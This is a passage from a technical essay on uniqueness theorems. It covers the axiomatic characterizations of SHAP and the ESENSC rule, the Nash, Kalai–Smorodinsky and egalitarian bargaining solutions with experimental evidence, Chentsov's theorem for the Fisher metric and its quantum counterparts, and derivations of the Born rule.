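Lundberg and Lee's theorem also wrongly claimed that symmetry is redundant because it follows from consistency, their name for strong monotonicity. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, refutes this with two features that are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. Removing the features in a fixed order and attributing to each the resulting fall in worth gives the first 3 − 1 = 2 and the second 1, although they are interchangeable. This method satisfies all of Lundberg and Lee's axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi had published a similar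 counterexample in an appendix five years earlier. Van Batenburg also proves a corrected theorem, which restores the symmetry axiom and applies both symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present. The error affected only the claim about which axioms lead to SHAP's values, not the values themselves for a given game.

### A rival with its own uniqueness theorem

Computing the exact Shapley value for n features requires the worth of all 2ⁿ coalitions, more than a million for 20 features. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that needs only 2n + 2, or 42 for 20 features. The rule averages what a feature contributes alone and what it contributes when added last. It then divides any remainder equally among the features for which at least one of these two contributions is not zero. In tests on house prices, the results were close to exact SHAP values.

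Five axioms uniquely determine ESENSC. Two are the familiar efficiency and null player axioms. A third restricts how the difference between two features' attributions can change from one game to another. A fourth applies to games with no interactions larger than pairwise, and requires the two features in each interaction to share its effect equally. The Shapley value satisfies these four axioms. The fifth, information parsimony, allows at most 2n + 2 coalitions to affect the result, where n is the number of features. This excludes the Shapley value when there are four or more features.

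Hiraki and colleagues prove that, with three or more features, any rule satisfying the first four axioms must depend on at least 2n + 2 coalitions. No rule would therefore satisfy all the axioms if the limit were lower, while a limit of 2ⁿ would readmit the Shapley value. Saving computation is a good reason to set some limit, but the exact number comes from the rule that the axiom is supposed to justify.

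With three features, 2n + 2 and 2ⁿ are both 8, so the fifth axiom excludes nothing and both rules satisfy the whole list. The two rules can still give very different results, as the glove example shows. Bob contributes nothing alone, and nothing when added last, because Carol's glove is already there. The same is true of Carol, so ESENSC gives everything to Ann. Similarly, two features in a model that can substitute for each other could both get an attribution of zero, even though the prediction would change if both were absent.

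## Bargaining solutions and the axioms that separate them

Many different lists of axioms lead to the Shapley value, but in bargaining theory, lists that share most of their axioms lead to different answers. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) studied two people who can both benefit from cooperating in more than one way and have to agree on which.

A two-person bargaining problem consists of a set of available payoff pairs and a disagreement point, which is the pair the players get if they fail to agree. The payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so each player's unit and zero point are arbitrary. The players can agree to a lottery between any two outcomes, so the set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. At least one available pair is better for both players than disagreement.

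A solution is a rule that chooses one available pair in every such problem. The candidate class contains all these rules and excludes any rule that uses information besides utilities, such as which player is poorer or what the players are bargaining over.

### Three lists of axioms

Nash's list has four axioms:

1. Efficiency: no available pair is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
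2. Symmetry: if exchanging the players leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
3. Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero point of a player's utility converts that player's payoff accordingly and has no other effect.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one does not, and the disagreement point stays the same, the choice stays the same.

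The only solution that satisfies all four axioms maximizes the product of the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Some versions add individual rationality, which requires that each player get at least their disagreement payoff, but *Two-Person Bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974) points out that this follows from the other axioms.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that replacing IIA with individual monotonicity in Nash's axioms also yields a unique solution. Individual monotonicity requires that if the options change so that one player's best possible payoff stays the same, while the other can get at least as much as before at every payoff the first might receive, the second player does not end up worse off. The solution gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gains.

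In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) dropped scale invariance and characterized solutions in which the players' gains always have the same ratio. Adding symmetry makes the gains equal, which gives the egalitarian solution. A standard set of axioms for this solution is symmetry, invariance to the choice of each player's zero point, weak efficiency (no available outcome is better for both players) and strong monotonicity (if more outcomes become available, neither player loses). Kalai's original list also included continuity. In *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, Carvalho shows that continuity is redundant if one player can always gain when the other gives something up.

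### One problem with three answers

Suppose Xavier's payoff x and Yvonne's payoff y can be any non-negative numbers with x + 2y ≤ 4 and y ≤ 1.5, and both get 0 if they disagree.

We can apply Nash's axioms by measuring Xavier's utility in units twice as large, so that u = x/2. The limits become u + y ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1.5. Without the cap on y, the problem would be symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency would give both players 1. The cap removes only outcomes where y is above 1.5, so by IIA the choice is still (1, 1), which is (2, 1) in the original units. The general proof also rescales the problem so that the pair with the highest product is (1, 1). Every available pair then satisfies u + y ≤ 2, because otherwise convexity would make some pair with a higher product available.

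The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction t of their largest possible payoffs, which are 4 for Xavier and 1.5 for Yvonne. So 4t + 2 × 1.5t = 4, which makes t = 4/7 and the payoffs (16/7, 6/7). The axioms require this result. When both maximum payoffs are rescaled to 1, the problem contains a smaller one with the same maximum payoffs and corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (4/7, 4/7) and (0, 1). By symmetry and efficiency, the solution to the smaller problem is (4/7, 4/7). By individual monotonicity, neither player can then get less than 4/7 in the full problem, and no other available pair gives both of them that much.

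The egalitarian solution sets x = y, which gives (4/3, 4/3). Here the smaller problem is a square in which neither player can get more than 4/3. Symmetry and weak efficiency require the solution to the smaller problem to be the corner (4/3, 4/3), and strong monotonicity ensures that neither player gets less in the full problem.

Two changes to the problem show how the solutions differ. The first raises the cap on y to 2. The second keeps the cap at 1.5 but replaces x + 2y ≤ 4 with x ≤ 4 and x + 5y ≤ 8.5. Under the second change, all the original outcomes are still available, and Yvonne can get more than before whenever x is above 1.

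| Solution | Original problem | Cap raised to 2 | Better options for Yvonne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 0.9) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (2.29, 0.86) | (2, 1) | (2.96, 1.11) |
| Egalitarian | (1.33, 1.33) | (1.33, 1.33) | (1.42, 1.42) |

Lowering the cap from 2 to 1.5 leaves (2, 1) available, so IIA requires any solution that selects (2, 1) under the higher cap to select it under the lower one too. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes because the most Yvonne could get has fallen. Individual monotonicity requires only that she not lose when the cap rises, so Nash's solution satisfies it in this case. But it violates the axiom in the last column, where Yvonne's payoff falls from 1 to 0.9 even though her options improve.

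IIA is compelling for one person choosing from a menu, but Nydegger and Owen describe two diners who must order the same dish. One prefers steak to roast beef, the other prefers roast beef, and they might settle on steak. Now suppose shrimp is also available. The first diner ranks it last, while the second ranks it first and steak last. Roast beef then looks like a natural compromise, so adding shrimp could change what they order even though they don't choose it.

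The three theorems are equally rigorous but give different answers to the same problem, so uniqueness cannot show that any of these solutions is canonical. The number of theorems that favor a solution is not much better as evidence. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, quote William Thomson's remark that Nash's solution satisfies many invariance conditions, so its frequent appearance in theoretical work is no surprise. Thomson added that ordinary people readily understand and endorse monotonicity.

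### Comparing two people's gains

The egalitarian solution depends on the units. If we double Yvonne's utilities, equal gains mean x = 2y, and the solution becomes (2, 1) in the original units. A theory that gives equal gains therefore needs a common unit for the two players' utilities, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not provide.

Scale invariance avoids this problem by making comparisons between people irrelevant. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* explains that allowing independent changes to each person's units is usually taken to rule out such comparisons. In Nydegger and Owen's example, a dollar might mean more to a destitute person than a million dollars to a billionaire, but under scale invariance this cannot affect the outcome. That is reasonable if nobody can make such comparisons, but if people can, it discards information that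 seems important for fairness. Navarro and Veszteg note that scale invariance is also practical, because it lets economists describe the same bargain in terms of wages, hours or utility without changing the result.

Some of the disagreement may be about which question a solution should answer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, want to predict what rational bargainers will agree to, and say their theory has only peripheral relevance to what is just or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) instead uses bargaining theory to formulate principles of justice, and argues against IIA. An arbiter might have another reason to favor monotonicity, since under Nash's solution Yvonne could gain by hiding some of her options.

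Separating these questions removes some of the conflict, because one solution could be best for prediction and another for fairness. But two people who are both asking about fairness can still disagree about whether Yvonne's best possible payoff should matter.

### Alternating offers

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two ways to derive a solution. One uses axioms, and the other models the negotiation as a game in which each player acts independently. The Nash program is the attempt to connect these two approaches, and Serrano (2020) argues in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* that it is still productive.

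Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known model in 1982. Two players take turns making offers until one accepts, and each round of delay reduces the value of any agreement. Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's at every stage, so neither relies on a threat they would not carry out. Under mild conditions, there is exactly one such equilibrium, and in it the players agree immediately.

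Suppose each round of delay reduces Xavier's and Yvonne's payoffs by 10%. In the original problem, Xavier proposes (2.105, 0.947). If Yvonne refused, she could propose (1.895, 1.053) in the next round, and Xavier would accept. But 1.053 a round later is worth 0.947 to her now, so she would gain nothing by refusing.

The two proposals have the same product, 1.99. The products are equal whenever both players discount at the same rate, because each proposal gives the other player what waiting would be worth. As the delay between offers shrinks, the proposals move toward each other along the edge of the available set. Since their products remain equal, they can meet only where the product is highest, at Nash's solution of (2, 1).

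This is a real operational result, since the model does not assume IIA or scale invariance. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, found that the same limit holds when the reason to settle is a risk that negotiations will break down. But the result depends on the details of the negotiation:

- If two people divide $1 and the first discounts the future twice as fast as the second, the first gets only a third in the limit.
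- If each round has a fixed cost instead, the player with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the dollar.
- If they can divide the dollar only into whole cents and a round of delay costs less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium.

The disagreement point also needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose two equally patient players are splitting a dollar, and one of them could leave and get 30 cents elsewhere. If those 30 cents are treated as the disagreement payoff, Nash's solution gives that player 65 cents. If the players instead alternate offers with negligible delay, the player gets only 50 cents, because a threat to leave for 30 is not credible. With an outside offer of 60 cents, the player would get exactly 60.

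Other procedures support other solutions. In 1984 Hervé Moulin described a game that begins with an auction and leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. So the case for Nash's solution is good for negotiations that resemble Rubinstein's game but does not extend to bargaining in general.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Nydegger and Owen tested the disputed axioms on 30 pairs of male students who bargained face to face. Each pair did one of three tasks. The predictions, in cents, assume that utility is proportional to money.

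| Task | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal money | Result in all 10 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide $1 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Divide $1, with at most 60 cents for the first player | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2 cents each to the first player and 1 cent to the second | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

The second task supports IIA over the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the third contradicts scale invariance. Equal division of the money explains all three results.

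Utility might not be proportional to money. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an experiment from 1979 that avoids this problem. The players divided 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning that player's own prize. For an expected utility maximizer who cares only about their own prize, utility is then proportional to the number of tickets, whatever the prize is worth.

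Scale invariance predicted an equal division of the tickets when the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. When each player knew only their own prize, the division was nearly equal, with an average difference of 2.5 tickets. In pairs where both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received an average of 34.6 more tickets than the other. A difference of 50 would have equalized their expected winnings. Knowing the other player's prize does not change the utilities, so no rule in the candidate class can explain why the two conditions differed.

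In Roth and Malouf's later experiment, 46 pairs divided chips. In some games, one player had to give up two chips for the other to gain one. Scale invariance predicted a difference of 37.5 chips in these games. But when players did not know what each other's chips were worth, the average differences ranged from 2 to 7.3. People seem to equalize whatever both can see, whether that is chips or money.

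The egalitarian solution also predicts agreements poorly when equality is wasteful. In another lottery game, one player could have up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and neither player's tickets reduced the number the other could have. The egalitarian solution gives both players 30, but 17 of 19 pairs agreed on 60 and 30.

Navarro and Veszteg studied 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, who had five minutes per round to divide 150 virtual hens by exchanging messages and offers. The 12 versions of the task differed in how many eggs each player's hens laid, how the eggs were taxed, and how many hens each player would get without an agreement. The results again contradicted scale invariance, because a player whose hens laid twice as many eggs usually got fewer hens.

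| Solution | Agreements that matched it | Average distance from agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division of money | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

Under deal-me-out, two players split the total equally unless that would give one of them less than their disagreement payoff. In that case, that player gets their disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. Equal division ignores the disagreement point, whereas the egalitarian solution gives both players equal gains over it.

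Some players accepted less than their disagreement payoff, violating the individual rationality that Nash's theory assumes. When equal division cost the better-placed player 17% of their disagreement payoff, 32% of agreements divided the money equally. That share fell to about 19% when the cost was 44%, and to zero when it was 62%.

Navarro and Veszteg conclude that their data support both IIA and monotonicity. The evidence for IIA is that taxes had little effect when they applied only to incomes above what players usually agreed on. The evidence for monotonicity is that taxes that did limit the usual agreements lowered the taxed player's earnings. This is weaker evidence against Nash's solution than for monotonicity, because Navarro and Veszteg set the tax thresholds so that Nash's solution would stay the same, and an unchanged solution also satisfies monotonicity.

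*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* studied alternating offers between players with different discount rates. It found that fairness influenced the outcome here too, along with learning and rationality, and that players were biased toward refusing unequal offers.

Defenders of scale invariance can reply that if people dislike inequality, their utility depends partly on the other player's payoff. Nydegger and Owen's chip task would then not be a rescaled version of dividing a dollar, and its result would not contradict the axiom. This reply is similar to redescribing the outcomes in the Allais choices. It protects scale invariance as a claim about utilities, but Nash's solution then can't be used to predict an agreement until someone has measured how much the players care about equality.

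## Chentsov's theorem and its failure for quantum states

The bargaining solutions differ because their axioms differ. Uniqueness can also disappear when the axiom stays the same but the class of candidates changes. Chentsov's theorem, which is about how easily we can tell two nearly identical probability distributions apart, is an example.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads rises by 0.001. The change is easier to detect if heads was rare to begin with. The Fisher metric reflects this by giving a small change in the probabilities the squared length

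Σ dpᵢ² / pᵢ

where dpᵢ is the change in the probability of outcome i. The squared length is 0.000004 for a fair coin and 0.000101 for a coin that lands heads 1% of the time, so detecting the change takes about 25 times as many tosses of the fair coin. For small changes, the squared length is twice the KL divergence.

The Fisher metric also limits how precisely anyone can estimate an unknown quantity θ. The Fisher information I is the squared length of a small change dθ, divided by dθ². By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate from n independent observations can have a variance below 1/(nI). For a coin's probability of heads p, I is 1/(p(1 − p)), and the observed share of heads has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is the minimum. This operational result does not use Chentsov's axiom. In machine learning, natural gradient descent uses the Fisher metric to measure a training step by how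 much it changes a model's predicted probabilities rather than how much it changes the model's parameters.

### Splitting an outcome

In 1972 Nikolai Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric that stays the same when a random process unrelated to the parameter splits an outcome. A Riemannian metric makes squared length a quadratic function of the changes in the probabilities, with coefficients that vary continuously with the distribution. The candidates are all the ways of choosing one such metric for each number of outcomes. *Hommage to Chentsov's theorem* (Fujiwara, 2022) gives the exact statement.

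Suppose that whenever a coin lands heads, someone spins a wheel that stops on red with a fixed probability λ and on blue otherwise. Heads, with probability p, becomes two outcomes with probabilities λp and (1 − λ)p. The wheel reveals nothing about p, and ignoring the color restores the original description. The two outcomes together contribute

(λ dp)² / (λp) + ((1 − λ) dp)² / ((1 − λ)p) = dp² / p

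to the Fisher metric, the same as before. Ordinary squared distance changes from dp² to (λ² + (1 − λ)²) dp², which is only half as much when λ is ½.

The proof takes the same route as Shannon's, from equal probabilities to fractions and then to all probabilities.

1. For n equally likely outcomes, relabelling makes no difference and the changes add up to zero, so the squared length must be αₙ Σ dpᵢ² for some number αₙ.
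2. Splitting each outcome into k equal parts shows that αₖₙ = kαₙ. This holds for all k and n only if αₙ = cn for some constant c.
3. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, splitting the outcomes into three parts, two parts and one part gives six equally likely outcomes. The squared length is 6c(3(dp₁/3)² + 2(dp₂/2)² + dp₃²) = c(2dp₁² + 3dp₂² + 6dp₃²), which is c times the Fisher metric.
4. Continuity extends the result to probabilities that are not fractions.

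Continuity is easy to defend here. Without it, we could add (Σ A(pᵢ) dpᵢ/pᵢ)² to the Fisher metric, where A is an irregular solution of Cauchy's equation with A(1) = 0. Although splitting preserves this term, because A(λp) + A((1 − λ)p) = A(p), nobody can write down such a function A.

The assumption that squared length is quadratic excludes some reasonable alternatives. One is (Σ |dpᵢ|)², which splitting also preserves and no other processing of the outcomes increases. Matsumoto's *On monotone metric of classical channel and distribution spaces* (2010) drops the assumption and still derives the Fisher metric. Its main new requirement is that, as the number of independent observations grows, the squared length per observation approaches the squared length for one. The proof converts a long series of observations, almost without loss, into a single draw from a normal distribution with an unknown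 mean, and back again. This conversion depends only on the Fisher information. The alternative (Σ |dpᵢ|)² fails the new requirement because its value per observation approaches 2/π times the Fisher metric.

### Extensions and their limits

Campbell (1986), in *An extended Čencov characterization of the information metric*, considered positive numbers xᵢ that need not add up to 1, such as counts of animals of different species. *Chentsov's Theorem* (2021) writes out the metrics that splitting leaves unchanged:

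A(T) (Σ dxᵢ)² + B(T) T Σ dxᵢ² / xᵢ

Here T is the total, and A and B can be any smooth functions that keep squared lengths positive. Splitting never changes T, so the axiom cannot determine how lengths depend on T. For probabilities, T is always 1 and the changes add up to zero, so only a multiple of the Fisher metric remains.

Trésor and colleagues write that Chentsov's invariance leaves a family of metrics and that the Fisher metric needs a further invariance under linear reparametrization. But in Chentsov's theorem as Campbell and Fujiwara state it, invariance under splitting is enough for probabilities. Trésor and colleagues may be confusing Chentsov's setting with Campbell's, but they use the claim only as an analogy, and their theorem about KL divergence does not depend on it. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) mistakenly equates Chentsov's axiom with independence from the choice of coordinates,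 which every Riemannian metric has. For example, we can describe a coin by its log odds instead of its probability and convert ordinary squared distance to match.

With infinitely many outcomes, whether the Fisher metric is unique depends on which transformations must preserve the metric. In *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012), Ay, Jost and colleagues required invariance under all sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that keep all its information about the parameter. These include discontinuous rearrangements of the outcomes. In *Uniqueness of the Fisher-Rao metric on the space of smooth densities* (2014), Bauer, Bruveris and Michor required invariance only under smooth relabellings. The Fisher metric is then still unique on a closed surface such as a sphere, and in higher dimensions, but not on a circle. Smooth relabellings cannot shuffle the points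 of a circle, so a metric there can also depend on how quickly the relative change dp/p varies from one point to the next. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) argues that both requirements are too strong for exponential families, such as the normal distributions, and that a smaller set of sufficient statistics is more natural.

Language models raise another problem, because they have a separate distribution for each context. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) cites Chentsov's theorem to justify calling the Fisher metric on a model's outputs canonical. The theorem does justify this for any one context, but invariance under splitting outcomes does not determine how much weight each context should get. Lebanon (2012), in *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry*, pointed out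 that the earlier theorems do not cover such conditional models and proved one that does. That theorem treats the inputs as interchangeable and leads to an equally weighted sum of Fisher metrics. Matsumoto instead considered an experimenter who can choose the input. The squared length of a change is then its squared Fisher length for the input that best reveals it, which does not define a Riemannian metric.

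Chentsov's theorem also leaves open how to compare distributions that are far apart. *An Information-Geometric Justification for Composite Coherence in Event-Based Narrative Extraction* (2026) notes that the Hellinger, Bhattacharyya and Jensen–Shannon distances all agree with the Fisher metric for small changes, up to a constant, and uses Jensen–Shannon for practical reasons. The meaning of a straight path is open too, because Chentsov found a family of definitions that splitting preserves. The midpoint between heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.7 if we average the probabilities, 0.75 if we average the log odds, and 0.724 along the shortest path in the Fisher metric.

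### A quantum metric for each kind of average

Physicists describe a quantum state by a density matrix. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of the outcomes of one measurement, and its off-diagonal entries affect the probabilities in other measurements. For any single state, we can choose a measurement for which the matrix is diagonal, with entries p₁, …, pₙ. A small change in the state can alter these probabilities and also introduce off-diagonal entries, which have no classical counterpart.

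Chentsov and Elena Morozova looked for Riemannian metrics on quantum states under which no physical processing ever makes two states easier to tell apart. According to *Characterization of symmetric monotone metrics on the state space of quantum systems*, they had a few candidates, but it was unclear whether any metric qualified. In 1996 Dénes Petz proved that infinitely many do. Up to a constant factor, the squared length is

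Σ |dρᵢⱼ|² / m(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where dρᵢⱼ is the change in row i and column j, and m(x, y) = y f(x/y). *Support-Projected Petz Monotone Geometry of Pure Two-Qubit Families* (2025) gives this form and the conditions on f. The function must satisfy f(t) = t f(1/t), and it must be operator monotone, which means that it is increasing when applied to matrices as well as to numbers. As *Comparing metrics for mixed quantum states* (2023) points out, t² is increasing for positive numbers but is not operator monotone. If we also set f(1) = 1, then m(x, y) is an average of x and y, so choosing a quantum metric amounts to choosing a kind of average.

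Suppose a system has two levels with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The last column of numbers below is the squared length of a purely off-diagonal change, relative to its length in the Bures metric.

| Metric | Average | Average of 0.8 and 0.2 | Relative squared length | A main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bures | arithmetic | 0.500 | 1 | limits on estimating one quantity |
| Wigner–Yanase | power mean with exponent ½ | 0.450 | 1.11 | measuring how far a state is from commuting with a quantity such as energy |
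| Bogoliubov–Kubo–Mori (BKM) | logarithmic, (x − y)/(log x − log y) | 0.433 | 1.16 | the response of a system in equilibrium to small disturbances |
| Right logarithmic derivative (RLD) | harmonic | 0.320 | 1.56 | limits on estimating several quantities at once |

The differences can be much larger. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the RLD squared length is 250 times the Bures one.

On the diagonal, the average of p with itself is p, so every metric in the family gives dp²/p. If all the states being compared commute, they share a basis in which their matrices are diagonal, so no off-diagonal changes occur and all the metrics reduce to the Fisher metric.

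Chentsov's proof fails for quantum states because it has to split some outcomes into more parts than others. A quantum process that splits two levels into different numbers of parts leaves a record of which level the system was in, and this record weakens or destroys the off-diagonal entries. A process that preserves those entries must split every level in the same way, which never changes the ratio of pᵢ to pⱼ. The metric can therefore depend on that ratio, and the function f describes how.

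### What the classical setting concealed

*Reverse Test and Characterization of Quantum Relative Entropy* (2010) shows that the Bures and RLD metrics are the smallest and largest in the family. Measuring a state is a kind of processing that produces classical data, so the Fisher metric of the data cannot exceed the quantum metric. The Bures metric is the largest Fisher metric that any measurement can give. Preparing a state from classical random data is also processing, so the quantum metric cannot exceed the Fisher metric of those data. The RLD metric is the smallest Fisher metric that the data can have. We can read a classical outcome and prepare it again without loss, so the two limits coincide for classical distributions.

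Further axioms can restore uniqueness, but the resulting metric depends on which ones we add. Requiring that some measurement can extract all the distinguishability the metric assigns to a small change singles out the Bures metric. *On the Uniqueness of the Chentsov Metric in Quantum Information Geometry* instead requires two kinds of straight path, one that averages states and one that averages their logarithms, to be dual. This means that the inner product of two directions stays the same when one is transported using the first kind of path and the other using the second. Among metrics that never increase under processing, only multiples of the BKM metric satisfy this requirement.

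The Fisher metric meets both extra requirements for classical distributions. The idea of distinguishability therefore always involved a choice, but the choice made no difference until researchers applied the idea to quantum states. The case for the Fisher metric still holds on probability distributions, where every metric in the quantum family agrees with it and the Cramér–Rao bound supports it independently. But the quantum case refutes the broader claim that only one measure satisfies the principle that processing cannot make things easier to tell apart. Dropping or weakening Chentsov's axiom would not have revealed this, because the quantum theorem uses the same principle.

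Matsumoto's argument from long series of observations also restores uniqueness if experimenters are limited to separable measurements, which exclude collective measurements of many copies of a state. The metric is again the Fisher metric of the best measurement. If collective measurements are possible, the argument does not apply, and several metrics remain.

Having many metrics is sometimes useful because each one provides quantities that processing cannot increase, and therefore a separate test of whether a process could turn one state into another. *Symmetries and monotones in Markovian quantum dynamics* (2019) derives a family of such quantities with a free parameter, which it traces to the variety of quantum metrics. Some physicists use metrics that violate the principle. *Comparing metrics for mixed quantum states* argues that one of these, the Sjöqvist metric, corresponds to no function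 on Petz's list, so processing can sometimes increase the distances it assigns.

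## Derivations of the Born rule

A quantum state gives each possible outcome of a measurement an amplitude, a real or complex number. The Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, says that the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude's absolute value. For example, amplitudes of √(1/3) and √(2/3) give probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Adlam and Barandes (2026) note in *Against Many Worlds* that experiments have confirmed consequences of the rule to as many as 13 decimal places.

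Physicists try to derive the Born rule because it is the only postulate of quantum mechanics that explicitly refers to probability, not because they doubt the rule. Between measurements, states change deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation, which does not explain why squared amplitudes should be probabilities.

### Gleason's theorem

When amplitudes are real numbers, we can picture states and outcomes as directions in space. A measurement with three outcomes is then a set of three perpendicular directions, and the amplitude of each outcome is the cosine of its angle to the state. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the three cosines add up to 1, as probabilities should.

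Suppose every direction in a space of at least three dimensions is assigned a non-negative number, and the numbers add up to 1 for every complete set of perpendicular directions. In 1957 the mathematician Andrew Gleason proved that these numbers must be the probabilities that the Born rule gives for some state or random mixture of states.

One axiom, additivity, is that the probabilities of a measurement's possible outcomes add up to 1. Another, noncontextuality, is that the probability of an outcome does not depend on which other outcomes the measurement could have had. Noncontextuality is easy to overlook because assigning a single probability to each direction already assumes it.

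*Summing to Uncertainty* (Zhang, 2026) uses as a counterexample a rule that makes probabilities proportional to the fourth powers of the amplitudes. Noncontextuality excludes this rule because, under it, an outcome's probability can depend on which other outcomes it is measured with. If an outcome has a squared amplitude of ½ and the other two have ½ and 0, its probability is ½. Rotating the other two directions around the first until their squared amplitudes are both ¼ raises the first outcome's probability to ⅔. In three dimensions, every direction belongs to infinitely many perpendicular triples, and only the Born rule gives it the same probability in all of them.

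Gleason's regularity axiom is that the numbers assigned to measurement outcomes are not negative. Without it, we could apply an irregular solution of Cauchy's equation to the Born probabilities, and the results would still add up to the same constant for every measurement. The axiom is easy to accept, since probabilities should not be negative anyway.

The theorem fails in two dimensions, where each direction is perpendicular to only one other. The axioms then don't connect the probabilities in one measurement with those in another, and the fourth-power rule satisfies them all. For an outcome at 30° to the state, it gives a probability of 0.9 instead of the Born rule's 0.75.

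In *Quantum states and generalized observables* (2003), Busch removed this exception by including generalized measurements, which can have more outcomes than the space has dimensions. One such measurement in two dimensions has outcomes at 0°, 60° and 120°, each with two thirds of the probability it would have in an ordinary measurement. For a state at 0°, the Born rule gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The fourth-power rule gives 2/3, 1/15 and 1/15, which add up to 4/5 instead of 1.

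The proof is also much shorter than Gleason's. *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* (2012) starts by dividing an outcome into n equal parts, each of which has 1/n of the probability by additivity. Scaling an outcome by a fraction therefore scales its probability by the same fraction, and non-negativity extends this to all real numbers. The probability must then be a linear function of the mathematical object that represents the outcome, and every such function has the form of the Born rule.

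Extending Gleason's theorem to qubits requires a stronger additivity axiom, which covers more kinds of measurement. *A Gleason-type theorem for qubits based on mixtures of projective measurements* (2018) shows that the axiom only needs to cover ordinary measurements and random choices between them.

Both theorems assume that outcomes have probabilities. That is reasonable if only one outcome occurs, but not if they all do.

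### Betting in many worlds

In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, the Schrödinger equation always holds and every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. The branches separate through decoherence, in which interaction with the surroundings makes interference between them extremely weak. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude. It isn't obvious what a probability of 2/3 could mean for a branch that is certain to exist.

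In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed an answer based on how a rational person who knew all this would bet. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned the argument into a theorem about preferences between acts, where an act includes the measurement and any payments that follow. The simplest case has two outcomes with equal amplitudes. Bet A pays a prize on the first outcome, and bet B pays it on the second. After either bet, the person can erase every record of the outcome except whether they won the prize. Both bets then lead to the same physical state, so someone who cares only about that state, and doesn't mind the erasure, must be indifferent between them.

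Now suppose the amplitudes are √(1/3) and √(2/3), with the prize on the second outcome. In the second branch, the winner makes another measurement with two equally weighted outcomes and keeps the prize either way. This splits the amplitude of √(2/3) into two amplitudes of √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3). There are now three branches of equal amplitude, two with the prize, so the bet is as good as one on two out of three equal outcomes.

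The same method shows that any two acts are equally good if they give each reward the same total weight. Wallace then constructs utilities as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, with weights in place of probabilities.

Four of Wallace's axioms concern which acts are available. The person can always receive any reward, create branches with any weights, and erase irrelevant records. If an act is available, so are sufficiently similar acts. The other six axioms concern rationality.

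| Axiom | Requirement | A policy it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | Preferences are complete and transitive | Preferring in a circle |
| Diachronic consistency | If all my future selves would prefer one continuation to another, so do I | Averaging over branches |
| Microstate indifference | Microscopic details that make no large-scale difference don't matter | Caring about the position of one atom |
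| Branching indifference | Branching that leaves rewards unchanged doesn't matter | Adding up rewards over branches |
| State supervenience | Preferences depend only on the physical states that acts produce | Using the weights of some other state |
| Solution continuity | Small enough changes to two acts do not reverse a strict preference | Refusing any risk of a terrible outcome, whatever its weight |

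Diachronic consistency does the work of vNM independence, because it lets the person replace a reward in one branch with an equally good bet.

The obvious rival to the Born rule is branch counting, which gives every branch equal weight. Suppose a measurement has two outcomes, and the first brings a prize worth 1. Under branch counting, the measurement is worth ½. But if the winner then makes another two-outcome measurement, two of the three branches have the prize, and the value rises to ⅔. Wallace points out that branch counting therefore cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency.

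The two axioms exclude different versions of the policy. If people average over branches, the winner doesn't care about the second measurement, because every later branch contains the prize. But the same person did care about it before the first measurement, which violates diachronic consistency. If people add up the prizes instead, the winner still wants the second measurement, so the conflict disappears. But wanting more branches with the same prize violates branching indifference.

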